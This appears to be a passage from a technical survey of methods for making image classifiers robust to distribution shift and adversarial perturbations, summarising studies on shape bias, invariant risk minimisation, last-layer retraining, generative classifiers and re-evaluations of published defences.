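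Designers can also scale up adversarial training itself. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates how far this could go on CIFAR-10 with the standard L∞ budget of 8/255. The researchers adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures, which they made with image generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula, which simplifies to

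> loss = A ÷ N^α + B(1 + q)^ζ ÷ D^β + E(1 + q)^ε

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and q measures how much the artificial pictures differ statistically from real ones. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. If α were 0.5, a network with four times as many weights would halve the first term. More pictures shrink the second term, and a lower q shrinks the second and third. Even with unlimited perfect pictures and an infinitely large network, a loss of E remains.

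The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, which is about the estimated accuracy of people. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The best network in the study reached 74% after a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction assumes almost a billion times more computation than the largest experiment used.

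The exact figures deserve little confidence because they rest on a long extrapolation and assume one family of networks and one training method. Better methods could reduce the resources needed, and the latest gain in the record did not come from scale. It is more certain that scale alone brings slow gains, but this finding applies only to attacks inside the L∞ ball.

### When wide coverage is good enough

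Broad training data works best for conditions that are common in the data and where mistakes do little harm. For example, a company that sorts customers' photographs and drawings can test a model on a sample of both and accept occasional errors. The company does not need to know whether the model generalised to drawings or learned from millions of them during training.

Average accuracy can hide a dangerous failure when the condition that causes it is rare. Suppose a car's camera system is right on 95% of ordinary images but only 20% of images in thick fog, and thick fog appears in 1% of images. Its average accuracy is still 94.25%. A designer would have to test the system on foggy images separately to notice the problem.

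Even large datasets contain few examples of rare conditions. If a condition appears in one picture in a million, a collection of 400 million contains about 400 examples, fewer than one for each ImageNet class. A network may not need an example for every class, since CLIP transferred what it learned from some drawings to others, but it does need some. Combinations of conditions are rarer still. If two unrelated conditions each appear in one picture in a thousand, they appear together in one in a million.

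Training on some examples of a condition does not guarantee robustness to stronger versions of it. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained networks on clean handwritten digits and on digits with slight Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.08. They then selected the ResNet-50s that did best on noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. These averaged 97.4% accuracy at that level, so a test that stopped there would have shown almost no problem, but their accuracy fell to 84.0% at 0.40 and 54.8% at 0.48.

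Li, Hong and colleagues also found that CLIP models adapted to new tasks could lose a disproportionate amount of accuracy under even a very mild shift if that shift was rare in CLIP's original training data. Further training on the shift made them more robust in general. A designer can therefore collect or simulate examples of a rare condition, but again must know about the condition in advance.

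Broad training data offers the least protection when someone chooses the inputs. A failure on one picture in a million hardly matters if pictures arrive at random, but an attacker who finds that picture can use it every time.

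## Methods that change which features a model uses

A designer can also try to control which features a network relies on. A network that recognised cows by their shape and ignored the grass would not need training pictures of cows on every background. But each such method needs information about which features are bad. This information may come from the designer's judgement, labels on the data or an assumption built into the network, and it can be as narrow as a perturbation set.

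### Shape instead of texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested which features networks use by combining the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When they named one of the two objects, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. Researchers call this share the shape bias.

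Noise, rain and snow easily distort texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable, so Geirhos and colleagues expected a network that used shape to be more robust. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept the original label. Since a cat could have the brushwork of any painting, texture no longer predicted the class. To check this, they tested networks limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The right class was among these networks' top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary pictures, but for only 10.0% of repainted ones.

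Training a ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures raised its shape bias to 81% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both sets together kept accuracy at 74.6% and reduced the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3. It improved performance on 13 of the 15 corruptions, none of which appeared in training. But in a separate test, the network trained only on repainted pictures did worse than the ordinary one on blurred pictures. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges.

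Here the designer decides that texture is the bad feature, which is reasonable for everyday objects but not for every task. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found that models for medical images depend most on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images depend more on texture than ordinary image classifiers do.

### Whether shape causes the robustness

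Repainting makes texture uninformative, but it also makes the training pictures much more varied, and either change could explain the gains. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by using edge maps, line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. Edge maps keep the shape and remove the texture without adding variety of style.

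The networks were ResNet-18s trained on 20 ImageNet classes, and all of them reached about 87% accuracy on clean pictures. The table shows how many of 100 pictures with conflicting cues each network classified by shape, and its average accuracy on the 15 common corruptions.

| Training pictures besides ordinary photographs | Classified by shape (of 100) | Accuracy under corruption (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
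| None | 11 | 64.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0 |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps and repainted photographs | 62 | 71.6 |
| Photographs blended with repainted edge maps | 22 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps made a network rely on shape more than training on repainted photographs did, but its accuracy on corrupted images was slightly below that of the ordinary network. The most robust network made little use of shape. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. If so, repainting is a form of data augmentation, which fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that repainting helped less on less familiar corruptions.

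Wider comparisons also do not support shape bias as a general remedy. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary images, and shape bias did not predict performance across all the other tests. According to *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024), networks with more shape bias are usually more robust to changes of style but less robust to noise.

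The measure is also doubtful. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Such low figures are realistic, because convolutional networks recognised the shape in only 4% of the conflicting pictures and the texture in 21% when they could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

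Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of using conflicting pictures. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after a smoothing filter reduced the texture. It kept only 28% after they cut each picture into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, compared with 76% for people. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of small parts. But by their own measurements, the filter left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, so the two losses don't fairly compare how much the network depends on texture and shape.

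### Features that work in every environment

Instead of naming the bad features, a designer can look for features whose link to the label changes from place to place. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, assume that the training data come in separate groups, called environments. Cows might stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. The method looks for features that allow one classifier to be the best possible in every environment:

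> min over Φ and w of [ sum over e of R_e(w∘Φ) ], where w must also minimise R_e(w∘Φ) in each environment e

Here Φ turns an image into features, w turns the features into an answer, and R_e is the average loss in environment e.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits:

1. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, then reversed 25% of the labels at random. A perfect reader of digits is therefore right 75% of the time.
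2. They coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and in 90% of cases in the other.
3. In the test environment, the colour matched the label in only 10% of cases.

Ordinary training favours colour, which predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on average across the two training environments. But a classifier that uses colour should be 80% confident in one environment and 90% confident in the other, so no single colour classifier is best in both. A classifier that uses the digit's shape should be 75% confident in each, so it meets the condition that the same classifier be best in both environments.

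The exact condition is hard to optimise, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty:

> sum over e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

In this version Φ outputs a score, and w is a number that multiplies it. For the digits, the score is the log-odds of one label. The slope is zero when making the scores slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that environment. For colour, the best score is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39 in one training environment and ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 2.20 in the other, so any fixed score incurs a penalty in at least one of them. For digit shape, the best score is ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25) = 1.10 in both.

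| Training | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary, on greyscale digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The method largely learned to ignore colour, although nobody had specified that colour was the problem. It could do this because colour matched the label at different rates in the two environments. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both, the method would have treated it as an invariant feature.

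### Why the invariance test often fails

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed how many environments the method needs. In their model, some features have a fixed link to the label, while the link for *d* others varies between environments. If an image depends linearly on these features and data is unlimited, the method finds the right classifier when there are more than *d* environments. With *d* or fewer, it relies on the varying features, and a classifier that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the right one.

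The coloured digits have one varying feature and two environments. Medical scans might differ between hospitals in 50 ways, including the scanner, the markings and the ages of the patients. If each hospital counts as one environment, the designer would need scans from at least 51 hospitals.

The result for non-linear data is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that some classifier almost minimises the penalised loss and behaves like the right classifier in the training environments, but gives nearly the same answers as a classifier from ordinary training in environments that differ enough. Its accuracy is close to zero if the link between the varying features and the label reverses. The theorem does not show that training would find this classifier, but the method cannot reject it, because the fault does not appear in the training environments.

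The practical penalty also has weaknesses. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) repeated the coloured-digit experiment with the roles swapped, so that colour was the stable feature. The penalty failed most clearly in this version.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods, including invariant risk minimisation, on seven collections of images from several sources. The study held out one source at a time for testing and trained 45,900 networks. Ordinary training on the pooled data matched or beat the specialised methods. On a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training averaged 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result. Part of that lead comes from using a larger network than most earlier studies did, but all nine methods in the main comparison had the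 same networks and the same amount of tuning.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also pointed out that many papers had not explained how to set values such as λ. On the coloured digits, a designer who picks the network with the best accuracy on held-back data from the training environments would choose the one that uses colour, since it scores 87% against 71% for the other network. Training on one environment and checking on the other also favours colour. Only data from the test environment would show which network is better, and a designer who has such data already knows something about the shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

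### Good features with too little weight

A network that performs badly on shifted images may still compute the features it needs. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs, kept its filters fixed, and used corrupted images to adjust only the scale and offset that its normalisation layers apply to each internal signal. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% on Gaussian blur and from 61.3% to 82.7% on speckle noise. They conclude that the network had already learned features that survive these corruptions but gave them little weight. The results suggest this but do not prove it, because changing the scale of early signals can also create new features in later layers.

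Retraining only the last layer is a stricter test, since it leaves every feature unchanged. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tried this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, about 95% of waterbirds appear over water and about 95% of landbirds over land. The method works as follows:

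1. The designer trains a network on these pictures in the ordinary way.
2. The designer freezes everything except the last layer, which combines the features into an answer.
3. The training program fits a new last layer to a small set of pictures in which each kind of bird appears equally often on each background.

Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from about 75% to about 93%, similar to the accuracy of methods that retrain the whole network using information about the backgrounds. The network evidently already had the features for recognising birds, and its old last layer had given too much weight to the background. It may have learned some of those features in its earlier training on ImageNet, which includes dozens of bird species.

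Retraining the last layer takes little compute, but it requires images in which the spurious link between background and label is broken. To collect them, the designer has to know that the background is the problem. A last layer retrained on balanced backgrounds may still rely on a hospital's scanner mark or on patterns that fog destroys. Retraining it also cannot add a feature that the network never learned.

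### Separating features without labels

Unsupervised disentanglement is a more ambitious plan. It aims to learn each underlying factor of an image separately, such as an object's size, colour or position, from unlabelled images. A designer could then find an unreliable factor and switch it off.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose two independent factors, size *a* and brightness *b*, both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two mixtures of them:

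> u = (a + b) ÷ √2
>
> v = (a − b) ÷ √2

These mixtures are also independent and normally distributed, with the same mean and variance. A program that converts *u* and *v* back into *a* and *b* and then draws pictures from them produces the same distribution of pictures. Therefore, unlabelled pictures cannot show whether the real factors are size and brightness or the two mixtures, however many pictures there are. The theorem extends this result to any two or more independent, continuously distributed factors, which have infinitely many such mixtures.

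The result assumes that the learner has no labels and that nothing restricts the kind of model or the way the factors produce pictures. It does not rule out methods that use a few labels, or that make a correct assumption about the model or how the pictures are produced. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random starting weights and tuning often mattered more than the choice of method. Without labels, they had no reliable way to pick out the models that had separated the factors well.

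Even separating the factors perfectly would solve only part of the problem, because a model that represented "cow" and "grass" separately would still need to learn which of them stops predicting the label on a beach.

### Editing features by hand

Sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's output as a combination of a few candidate features, let a person decide which features a model should use. Marks, Rager and colleagues did this for a small language model in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They looked at the texts that activated each influential feature and removed the features that seemed to represent gender. On biographies with all four combinations of gender and profession, accuracy rose from about 62% to 88%, and further training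 on the original data brought it to about 93%.

Unlike last-layer retraining, this method needed no examples of male nurses or female professors. It depended instead on a person who could interpret the features and knew that gender was irrelevant to the task. This approach works less well for the faint but predictive patterns that image classifiers use, because people cannot see them.

An edit also works only if the autoencoder describes the network well enough, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared simple classifiers built on autoencoder features with classifiers built directly on a language model's activations. The tests included data that had shifted since training, and the autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage.

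### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns only what separates the classes, so it can stop at the grass if grass is enough. A generative classifier learns what the images in each class look like and chooses the class that best explains the image:

> answer = the class y with the highest p(x given y) × p(y)

A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, can also classify images. A program adds noise to the image and runs the model to remove it, first given the label "cow", then "camel", and so on. The program then chooses the label with the smallest average error.

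Suppose a picture shows a cow on sand. Sand is nine times as likely in a picture of a camel as in one of a cow, so a classifier that had learned only the background would answer "camel". But the horns, legs and coat are each four times as likely in a picture of a cow. If these clues are all independent and both animals are equally common, the odds favour a cow by 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 9, or about 7 to 1.

Li, Kumar and Pathak, in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), reported the best results to date on five benchmarks of shifted images and text, without telling the models which features were spurious. They attribute this to generative classifiers modelling all the features, good and spurious. The background therefore still affects the answer, and a strong enough spurious feature can outweigh the rest. In the example, sand that was 100 times as likely with camels would reverse the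 answer. The method assumes that good evidence usually outweighs bad. This is weaker than assuming that the bad features are known, but it can still be wrong. The method also takes far more computation, since the model processes each image many times for every class.

### Agreement across resolutions and layers

Some designers try to build robustness into the architecture, so that training doesn't have to identify bad features or generate attacks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed one such design in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). It relies on agreement across several resolutions and several depths in the network, based on the idea that a real object should be recognisable at each of them.

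*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that makes copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each and feeds them all into one network. Several layers of the network each produce class scores. A rule called CrossMax rescales these scores so that neither an overconfident layer nor an unusually high score for one class can dominate. It then takes, for example, the third-highest score for each class.

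The design seemed to work. Without adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 under standard attacks. Attacks that pushed a blank image towards a class also produced recognisable pictures of that class, as they had with earlier robust networks.

Zhang and colleagues retrained the defence from its published code and attacked 100 test images within an L∞ budget of 8/255. The random noise and the CrossMax rule had masked the gradients, so the team generated attack images on a version that averaged the layers' scores instead, then tested them on the real defence. They also averaged gradients over many random draws. The table shows how accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as they improved the attack.

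| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 88.9 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0 |
| Using attacks made for the averaging version | 32.6 |
| Also averaging over random draws | 27.5 |
| Also changing the loss and adding steps | 11.3 |

On CIFAR-100, the improved attack lowered accuracy from 47.9% under AutoAttack to 13.8%. The defence failed against perturbations within an ordinary norm ball, so fog or warping was not needed to break it. The recognisable attack images were poor evidence of robustness. Testing mistakes can also make a defence look weaker than it is, as the first version of the re-evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations larger than the limit.

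### Coupled oscillators

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* replaces ordinary neurons with small rotating units. Each unit repeatedly adjusts its direction towards those of its neighbours, so a disturbance in a few places should not spread easily. Before training on labels, the network learns to predict one altered version of a picture from another. The design relies on the assumption that useful features are those on which neighbouring units can align.

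The rotating units matter most for the reported robustness. On CIFAR-10, under an L∞ attack with a budget of 8/255, the model with these units reached 65.0% robust accuracy without the prediction stage and 76.6% with it. An ordinary ResNet-50 with the same prediction stage reached 0.2%. Training the model with rotating units took about 1/360 of the computation used to train a leading adversarially trained model.

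Randomness is probably not the main reason for the high score, because a version without random starting directions reached 76.8% under the same test. But adversarial images generated on an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered the random version's accuracy to 70.6%. An attacker with full access could also use those images, so the random version's true robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%, and the main test must have missed some successful attacks. The paper acknowledges that stronger attacks might lower the figure further. A search designed for this network, like the one that defeated the multi-resolution ensemble, would be a better test.

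The robustness is also sensitive to the model's settings. Letting each unit rotate in four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy from 86.8% to 92.1% but reduced robust accuracy to 0.03%. The paper gives a conjecture about the cause but no theory that predicts which settings will work.

The tests cover L∞ and L2 attacks, random Gaussian noise and the 15 common corruptions. Average accuracy under the corruptions was 82.6%, about 4 points below clean accuracy, and the prediction stage improved accuracy on all 15. This is evidence of robustness to random distortions that the designers did not train against. But the tests did not include a search for the most damaging snow, warping or change of colour, so they do not show how well the network would resist an attacker outside the two norm balls.
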